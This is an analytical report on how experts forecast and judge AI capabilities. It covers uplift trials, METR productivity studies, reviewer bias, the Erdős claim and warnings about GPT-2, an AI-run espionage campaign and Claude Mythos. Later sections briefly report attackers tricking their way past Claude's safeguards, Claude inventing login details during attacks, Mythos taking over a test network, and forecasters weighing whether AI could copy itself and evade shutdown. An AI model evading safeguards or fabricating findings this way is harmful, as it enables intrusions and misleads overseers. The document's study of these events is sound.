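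The panel's estimates became much more similar after the trial, but participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results. Some may simply have moved towards the group, which would reduce disagreement without making anyone more accurate.

The researchers also asked the panel how the results of a future trial would change its estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the yearly risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%, close to the earlier panel's 1.25% for an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The panel therefore expected a fivefold advantage from AI to little more than double the risk. This makes sense if most of the obstacles to an attack lie outside the laboratory, or if most of the risk comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

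These answers are not fully consistent. Before the trial, the panel's median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and its median estimate of the risk was 0.3%. Yet it put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial showed a 25% success rate. Panel members may have seen success in a later trial as a sign of faster progress, but it is also hard to give consistent answers about such small probabilities.

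### Would newer models help novices more?

Once the panel members knew the results, they expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Most had lowered their forecasts, and half of the answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. That is close agreement given that only four of 77 people succeeded, a result consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

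The transcripts suggest that 7% is too low. Of the 56 novices with AI who requested the correct materials for assembling DNA, only 12 completed the task, which at first suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

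Choosing the materials required no laboratory skill, and the AI models often gave bad advice about it. Newer models are less likely to do so. People who concluded from the trial that reading can't replace hands-on experience were therefore partly wrong about why the novices failed. The reanalysis doesn't show that better advice would have helped many more people complete all three tasks, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial by early December 2026. If a repeat finds that 20% of novices with AI succeed, the panel that overestimated AI in the first trial will have underestimated it in the second.

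Such evidence is also slow to arrive. In an essay for METR, the trial's designer writes that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The designer recommends a large trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks in between, and also notes that this trial covered only one danger, a novice learning laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and nobody can say in advance exactly what success would look like.

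### The trial of software developers

METR found a similar gap between expectations and results in software. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%.

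After finishing, the developers still wrongly estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. Their error is a reason for caution about relying on users' reports, which are often the first evidence available when a new model comes out.

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to reduce task time by 18% for the original developers, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

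METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. So the study was missing the people and the work that AI was likely to speed up most. METR also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

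METR's descriptions of these results differ in emphasis. In its detailed account, METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase in speed, although interviews with developers made an increase seem likely. In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) wrote that the data suggested newer models caused "material acceleration". The two statements are compatible, but an official who read only the progress report would probably have been more confident than the data justify.

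METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems. Everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a program that adapts an AI model, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models to use. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had only one task, and since everyone had AI, it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. But it is some evidence that the effect of AI on this kind of work is growing quickly, and that the 2025 result no longer describes current models.

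Larger estimates of AI's effect on research depend on evidence that outsiders can't examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Experts who want to evaluate the estimate must therefore rely mostly on METR's judgement.

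### Which results would change minds?

Researchers can also ask experts in advance what evidence would change their views. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2025 pilot with eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. They asked for the probability that AI progress would become about three times as fast before 2029, meaning that AI would improve as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured improvement by how much more computing power an older method would have needed to match a newer model.

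The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. A result like this would therefore settle most of the disagreement about speed but barely change the typical specialist's estimate.

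Evidence that AI progress had sped up would not settle the disagreement about harm. Participants estimated the chance of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The specialists' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but they remained far apart. Specialists mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform society. Superforecasters were divided about AGI and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such extreme effects.

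The pilot had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so these medians could easily change in a larger study. The specialists were also an unusual group, chosen for their technical research or their experience in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The pilot supports the finding that people can agree about a capability and still disagree about its consequences more strongly than it supports any particular probability.

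An earlier project looked for such evidence more systematically. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks discussing their reasons and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. A crux was useful only if it would have an answer by 2030.

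Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates, or one percentage point out of twenty. This is partly because the sceptics' estimate was so low. Even a result that made them think a catastrophe ten times as likely would raise their estimate only from 0.12% to 1.2%, leaving a gap of nearly 19 points.

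The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do serious damage and whether people would have time to respond. Results from the next few years can show how quickly AI is improving, but they are weak evidence of how well institutions will cope several decades from now, so the next striking result is unlikely to unite the experts.

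### Scores come sooner than expected and practical effects later

AI did well on a virology test sooner than experts expected, but it helped novices and developers less than they expected. The first finding has much more support, because forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, programming and several other subjects.

The second half depends mainly on two trials that are less independent than they look. Both tested models from the first half of 2025 with people who had not yet learned to use them well, so experts may have misjudged that generation of AI, not practical effects in general. The tendency to overestimate effects may also have little to do with AI, since Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters usually overestimate the effects that social science experiments will find.

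Other practical effects arrived faster than expected. Forecasters greatly underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which depends on people finding the products useful enough to pay for. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts always overestimate AI's practical effects. It doesn't show that AI makes customers more productive, because people can misjudge their own productivity, as the developers who felt faster while working more slowly did.

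The simplest explanation may be that practical effects lag behind scores. After a model gets a high score, people still have to learn how to use it, developers have to build tools around it, and the model may need to stop making the occasional mistake that ruins a long project. Experts who expect the practical effect as soon as the score appears will be too early, but not necessarily wrong about its eventual size. Alternatively, some work, such as handling living cells, may depend on skills that people can't learn from written advice, however good it becomes. Repeating the novice trial with current models would be the best available test. A much higher success rate would support the first explanation, while another result near 5%, from novices who had received correct advice, would suggest a more lasting barrier.

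## How interests and prior commitments affect the judgement of rival work

If someone repeats the novice trial with current models, the people asked to interpret it may include an employee of an AI company, a virologist with decades of lab experience, and a biosecurity specialist who has already published a prediction of the outcome. Critics might call all three biased, but for different reasons.

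The employee has an interest, meaning something to gain or lose from the verdict, such as money or status. The virologist has a commitment to a method. When someone has done laboratory work for decades, their skills, students and standards of good research all depend on that method, which can make a rival approach look worse than it is even if no money is involved. The specialist has a prior belief, meaning a view of what was likely before seeing the result. Everyone has prior beliefs, and many are well founded.

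One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change the verdict. If only interest were at work, the employee would judge differently after moving to a competitor. The virologist would more readily accept the same result if it came from a familiar method. Someone with only a strong prior belief would doubt the claim whoever made it, but would accept it as evidence accumulated.

The three usually occur together, partly because optimists about a topic are more likely to work on it. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that this selection should make experts systematically biased even if people's beliefs about the value of their work are correct on average. This applies to people who build AI systems and to people who study their dangers.

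### When it is rational to doubt the evidence

Discounting evidence because it contradicts a strong belief can be correct, even though it sounds like prejudice. In a made-up example, a company reports that its model has a surprising new ability. Four in five such reports come from sound tests, which always give the right answer. The rest come from flawed tests, which find the ability half the time whether or not the model has it. Before the report, one expert gave the ability a 1% chance of being real and another gave it 90%.

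| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ability is real, before the report | 1% | 90% |
| Chance that the test was sound, after the report | 7% | 88% |
| Chance that the ability is real, after the report | 8% | 99% |

The sceptic's 7% comes from comparing the two ways in which the company could have got a positive result:

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 7%.

The two experts agreed about how reliable such tests are and read the same report, but they now disagree completely about whether this test was any good. Neither has made a mistake, because the sceptic gave the ability a 1% chance of being real and so finds a flawed test a much more likely explanation.

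The same arithmetic applies to the sceptic. A positive report is nine times as likely if the ability is real as if it is not, so each report multiplies the odds by nine. A sceptic who starts at 1% should be at 8% after one report, 45% after a second from an independent team, and 88% after a third. Someone who still says 1% after all three has stopped responding to evidence, unless there is reason to think that the tests share a flaw.

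Motivated reasoning can also be less obvious. An expert might decide that a test was flawed because its result was surprising, and then cite the supposed flaw as a further reason to disbelieve the result, which counts the same prior belief twice. It is sensible to check an implausible report more carefully than a plausible one, but an expert who looks for flaws only in unwelcome reports will find them only there, and may conclude that the other side does worse research.

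### Rating studies that agree or disagree

In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler published two experiments on how prior beliefs affect scientists' judgement of evidence. In the first, graduate students in the sciences rated research reports more highly when they agreed with the conclusions. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its findings, and become sceptical if they don't.

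The second experiment involved people on opposite sides of a real dispute. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes how Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics and asked them to evaluate an invented study of telepathy. Koehler varied whether the study found evidence of telepathy and how well it was designed, for example its method of randomisation and whether the judges were blind to the correct answers. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied.

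Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that supported their own side. The sceptics did this somewhat more, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. Most of the written comments were critical, and well-designed studies did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than badly designed ones. The sceptics criticised the better-designed study less, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

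The sceptics had good grounds for doubting telepathy, and the calculation above shows that anyone with such grounds should suspect a flaw in a positive study. Koehler acknowledged that this kind of reasoning might justify the pattern. He also found that agreement affected general ratings of quality more than answers to specific questions, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. The result can reasonably change a reader's opinion of a whole study, but it doesn't change whether the described randomisation procedure is adequate. Officials could therefore get more useful answers by asking experts about particular steps, preferably before telling them the result.

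The experiment also can't separate the effect of belief from the effect of commitment. Koehler recruited his participants through parapsychological and sceptical organisations, so many had probably argued for their side in public. About two-thirds of those contacted did not reply, and those who did may have held stronger views than the rest.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect of prior beliefs. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023), a conference poster, reports that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists' ratings more than undergraduates'. Yet only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, recognised weak experimental results. They may have relied more on their beliefs because those beliefs were better informed.

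### Reviewing work close to one's own

Grant reviewers often judge work that could compete with their own for money and attention, so their interests could affect their judgement more than in Koehler's experiments. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment on this at a US medical school. The school asked for short research proposals on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished medical scientists, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it.

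A librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords. The researchers compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers to measure how close the proposal was to the evaluator's field. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. This is a large gap, since the standard deviation was 1.7 points after the researchers allowed for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

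Boudreau and colleagues found little evidence that specialists judged proposals more harshly to protect their territory. A competitor should be most threatening when a proposal is both close to the evaluator's own work and highly novel, but the researchers found no extra penalty for that combination. Senior and junior scientists also behaved alike. The researchers think specialists were harsher because they noticed more flaws. However, these tests are indirect, and a mild dislike of competitors that nearly everyone shared might produce a similar pattern.

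They also found that evaluators marked down only the most novel fifth of proposals, by an amount comparable to the effect of closeness. A little novelty raised scores. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. This finding is less secure than the one about closeness because nobody can assign novelty at random and because the finding rests on 689 of the 2,130 evaluations. It raises the concern that experts may also mark down unprecedented AI results, although a grant proposal describes work not yet done, whereas an AI result already exists and others can often test it.

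The experiment did not measure how good the proposals were. The specialists may have been too harsh, or the others may have missed real problems. Very novel ideas may also fail more often, in which case low scores were appropriate.

The economist Danielle Li studied the committees that review applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a setting where quality could be estimated. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. According to an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

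Good researchers get cited more, so related reviewers could favour an applicant because the applicant is good. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. If permanent members are biased towards their own area, related applicants should benefit whatever the quality of their applications, whereas if the members are better informed, strong applications should benefit and weak ones should suffer.

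Measuring the quality of rejected applications was harder. Applicants to the NIH often do much of the research beforehand and publish it even if they get no grant, so Li matched applications to papers that appeared soon afterwards and counted their citations. These were the main results in the 2013 draft:

- Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3%. This is a relative increase, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%.
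- Committees were over 50% more sensitive to quality when an applicant was related to at least one permanent member.
- Treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would have lowered the quality of funded research by two to three per cent.

Li's later analysis found a larger benefit for the best applications. Among those that led to papers in the most-cited 1% of their field, each related permanent member added 2.1 percentage points to a 28.2% chance of funding. One would expect this if related reviewers recognised good work as well as liking work that resembled their own.

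The net gain from expertise was small, and the published paper says only that its benefits "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Citations may also favour established topics, which would make insiders' judgement look better than it is. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) adds that favouritism could discourage newcomers from entering a field, an effect that citations to existing applications would not capture. Even so, the study is a strong argument against automatically excluding specialists from judging AI results in their own area.

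The two studies found opposite biases. Specialists were harsher on work close to their own at the medical school and kinder to it at the NIH. In a presentation on grant review, Gallo (2016) also reported that more expert reviewers gave harsher scores. The setting may explain the difference, because NIH committees discuss applications together and know who wrote them, while the medical school's evaluators scored anonymous ideas alone. An official therefore can't correct a specialist's verdict by adding or subtracting a fixed amount based on how close the work is to the specialist's own.

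### When a leading scientist dies

Powerful researchers may also affect a field without reviewing anybody's work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died prematurely. They could use these deaths to study a researcher's influence because the timing usually has little to do with how promising the field is. In an early version of the paper, which covered 452 deaths, they found that the dead scientists' collaborators published much less in the area, while people who had never worked with them published 8.6% more on average.

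The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. This suggests that their ideas were good and that something had kept the newcomers out. Azoulay and colleagues say that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

The study did not observe a leader rejecting a good idea. Outsiders may have feared a hostile reception that would never have come, or may have thought the leader's group would solve the interesting problems first. The 8.6% increase is also modest. The finding matters for real-time judgement because officials who consult a field's most prominent figures may hear little from people who disagree with them, even if those figures answer honestly.

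### The perceptron dispute

AI has a well-known case of a leading group judging a rival method. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. Its supporters made extravagant claims for it. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the research, expected that the machine would one day walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious.

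Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT preferred symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's machines could and could not do. A small example shows the kind of limit they identified. A unit with two inputs should switch on if exactly one input is on. It adds up the strengths of the active inputs, *a* and *b*, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. The task imposes four conditions:

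- with neither input on, 0 must not exceed *t*;
- with only the first on, *a* must exceed *t*;
- with only the second on, *b* must exceed *t*;
- with both on, *a* + *b* must not exceed *t*.

No numbers can satisfy all four conditions, because if *a* and *b* each exceed *t*, and *t* is at least 0, their sum must also exceed *t*. Training the unit for longer cannot help. The book proved more general results about larger perceptrons, including limits on their ability to tell whether a figure is in one piece.

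A second unit solves the small problem if it switches on only when both inputs are on and its signal cancels theirs. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they judged, without proof, that extending the research in that direction would be "sterile". Training such networks was a serious unsolved problem in 1969, so pessimism was reasonable, but a 1986 paper popularised an effective method. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many layers.

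The sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied how the field came to remember the dispute over neural networks. According to the "official history", Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this interpretation took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own funding and authority, and its proponents needed to justify its position. At the time, researchers could interpret the same results in several ways. When work on neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the history.

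Minsky and Papert's mathematics was correct, and their motives have no bearing on theorems that anyone can check. Motive matters more for their prediction about larger networks, which other researchers had to take largely on trust. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay written after the revival of neural networks, Papert says he is not a neutral observer. He also acknowledges that some hostility lay behind the book and that he and Minsky were concerned about money going to the rival approach.

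Interest, commitment and prior belief all favoured the same judgement in this case, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The book was only one of the reasons that research on neural networks declined. But a careful official in 1969 could have checked which conclusions the book proved and found that its most consequential one was an opinion.

### The Erdős claim of October 2025

A more recent dispute began with a developer promoting its own work. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of them are still open. Slashdot reported that Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in October 2025 that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdos problems" and made progress on 11 others.

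Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025), he said "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper containing a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers but had not solved the problems itself.

Competitors criticised the mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI's staff had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

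Hassabis and LeCun both worked for competitors. Hassabis's company was building AI systems for mathematics and had no reason to think the goal unrealistic. LeCun, however, had long argued that language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so he had a commitment and a prior belief as well as an interest. Their remarks were justified but added no evidence to Bloom's correction. Bloom's explanation was convincing because anybody could look up the papers, and because he had to admit he hadn't known about them.

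OpenAI's interest deserves the same scrutiny. The claim would have been excellent publicity, and asking Bloom what "open" meant would have prevented the error. The Decoder notes that the wording made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs independently. This doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive. People at a company that hopes for such a breakthrough may be less likely to question a report of one, so honest mistakes of this kind are a predictable effect of interest or commitment.

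Anyone who believed OpenAI's false claim would have overestimated GPT-5, but the model had still done something useful, which people who remembered only the mockery might have overlooked. It had found old solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, which helps mathematicians even though it is much less impressive than solving the problems.

The correction also left open whether AI could soon solve such problems itself. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from the October episode that language models could only look up other people's mathematics.

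When a company exaggerates, it is rational to doubt its next announcement. Suppose the sceptic in the earlier example learned that two in five reports came from flawed tests, instead of one in five. A new report should then multiply the sceptic's odds by four instead of nine, which would raise a belief of 1% to about 4% instead of 8%. Exaggeration therefore makes experts more likely to miss a real advance later, unless someone independent checks the new result. The company's record hardly mattered once outside mathematicians had verified the May proof.

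### What an interested verdict is worth

An official learns less from a verdict when the person giving it has an interest in the matter, because that person might have said the same thing whatever the facts were. The verdict can still be right. OpenAI's competitors were right about the Erdős claim, and the leaders of AI companies forecast recent progress better than most other groups.

In another made-up example, 2% of AI results matter. A developer promotes 90% of its results that matter, but also 60% of those that don't. A competitor praises 50% of the results that matter and only 5% of the others.

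| What an official hears | Chance that the result matters |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| The developer promotes it | 3% |
| The developer does not promote it | 0.5% |
| The competitor dismisses it | 1% |
| The competitor praises it | 17% |

An official learns little from a developer's enthusiasm or a competitor's scorn, because both are to be expected whether or not the result matters. Praise from a competitor is much more informative because competitors rarely praise results that don't matter. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a finding against a researcher's own theory should carry the same weight as one in its favour. The unfavourable finding should usually count for more if the researcher would have been reluctant to publish it.

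This approach requires knowing which verdict would serve the person's interest, which is often unclear for dangerous abilities. A developer that announces a dangerous model may attract customers who want the most powerful system, or regulators. Competitors' remarks about Anthropic's Claude Mythos are hard to interpret because playing down a rival's model could protect their own sales or discourage rules that would affect every company. People who warn about AI for a living also have reputations and funding at stake.

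An expert's interests matter least when outsiders can check the claim. Readers could confirm Bloom's correction by opening the papers, and could have confirmed Minsky and Papert's theorems without knowing anything about their funding. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a claim that a model has made a serious attack more likely. An official who has to rely on such a claim can still ask the expert which parts others have verified, what evidence would change their mind, and whether they would say the same if a different company had produced the result.

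## Reactions to four AI warnings, 2019 to 2026

In four well-known cases, an AI result led people to warn of serious harm, and outsiders could check much more in some cases than in others. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019. Anthropic reported a largely AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025 and restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. In October 2026, researchers using AI found a dangerous flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Each time, some people expected serious harm and others suspected exaggeration. Some of those judgments can now be compared with what happened.

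### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. It published a small version but held back the full one because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and online abuse. In the announcement, OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many people remember a stronger claim, that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

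Outsiders could read the technical paper, try the small version of GPT-2 and see samples OpenAI had selected, but only a few journalists could try the full model. Within days, Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other researchers from reproducing the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University saw GPT-2 as unsurprising progress that had caused a needless panic. Both relied on open publication for their own research, and Nvidia was building large language models too. OpenAI also stood to gain from the publicity, which came a month before it set up a profit-making arm to attract investors.

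OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then two Brown University graduates had published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding OpenAI's model could no longer stop anyone determined to have one. OpenAI reported with the final release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, it had mostly been able to monitor public forums, and convincing machine-written text is hard to recognise, so the finding is better evidence against widespread misuse than against a small amount.

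The critics were right that releasing GPT-2 would do little visible harm. Those who also thought the model unremarkable look less perceptive, because OpenAI scaled up the same basic method to build the models behind ChatGPT. The kind of misuse described in the 2019 warning did later occur. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that were using its newer models, though none had gained much of an audience. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, which was too weak to make much difference. It looks better as a prediction about language models over the following five years, although the harm still seems to have been smaller than many people feared.

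### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Outsiders could check almost none of this, because only Anthropic had the records of what Claude did. It did not name the targets. Security researchers such as Kevin Beaumont complained that it had also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. A day later Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

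Other critics doubted the story itself. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, asked why attackers could get such good work out of a model that was often unhelpful to everyone else. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, told a US senator who had called for urgent regulation that he was "being played" by people who wanted rules that would hurt open models. Meta was known for releasing open models, so it stood to lose from such rules. Anthropic's interests were mixed. In its report, it advertised Claude's abilities but also admitted that attackers had tricked their way past its safeguards and that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. These admissions are easier to believe than the claim that the campaign was the first of its kind, because Anthropic had less reason to make them up.

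A year later, attacks run largely by AI were no longer unusual. The journalist Alexander Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to carry out many of the steps in an attack. One of these, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October 2026. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), he adds that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

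It is therefore now hard to argue that AI could not have done most of the work. The complaint about evidence still stands, because attacks by other people with other tools cannot confirm Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% for this one. The best judgment available in November 2025 was probably that the claim was plausible but unproven. The fact that Anthropic had published no evidence was not a good reason to conclude that the claim was false.

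### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and warned that the consequences "could be severe". It gave access only to 11 partners, including Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

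Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years. But 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed in mid-April, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, and publishing those would have helped attackers. For many of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This stops a company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't let outsiders judge how serious the discoveries are in the meantime.

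The most useful independent evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had early access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any exercise at that level. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated company network, where a complete takeover required 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. Because there were only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

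AISI warned that the test network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that, once it had access, Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but that nobody could say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

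### Who dismissed Mythos, and why

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". As a direct competitor, he had an obvious reason to play down the danger. NewsX (2026) quoted LeCun's verdict of 9 April: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". By then he had left Meta to build a company around a different approach to AI.

LeCun was replying to the security company Aisle, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. Aisle had claimed that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis, but it had shown those models the relevant code, which made their task much easier than finding a flaw somewhere in a large program. Aisle also sells its own AI security tools, so it had a reason to argue that customers did not need Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had no rival model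 to sell, said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that, on the evidence so far, Mythos might not be a step change.

Gary Marcus's objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* were more specific. He argued that Anthropic had made the task easier by switching off a protection that real software would have, that open models could already do part of the work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He concluded that Mythos was a proof of concept and not an immediate threat, which is close to what AISI found. But in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he also praised Anthropic for holding the model back and argued that governments should oversee such releases.

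An improvement can look incremental on one measure and large on another. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known hacking benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and he regards the difference as solid progress but not a leap. But the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The odds of success, which tend to grow steadily as models improve, were about two and a half times as high for Mythos. Neither figure measures how much more damage an attacker could do.

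Specialists with less at stake tended to take a middle position. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised two US presidents, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues saw Mythos as "pretty much what was expected". He thought defenders should take it seriously, but he expected far less harm than in the worst case. Ciaran Martin called it "a big deal" but said it was unlikely to be the end of the world.

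Swire and Ciaran Martin also explained why so many security professionals sounded more alarmed. Swire said that corporate security chiefs and security vendors have a rational incentive to point out severe consequences, and Martin said that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity". For example, a security chief who would lose fifty times as much from a missed attack as from a needless warning should warn whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. The warning can be sincere, but it shows only that the chief does not consider the danger negligible, so an official would learn more by asking for the probability.

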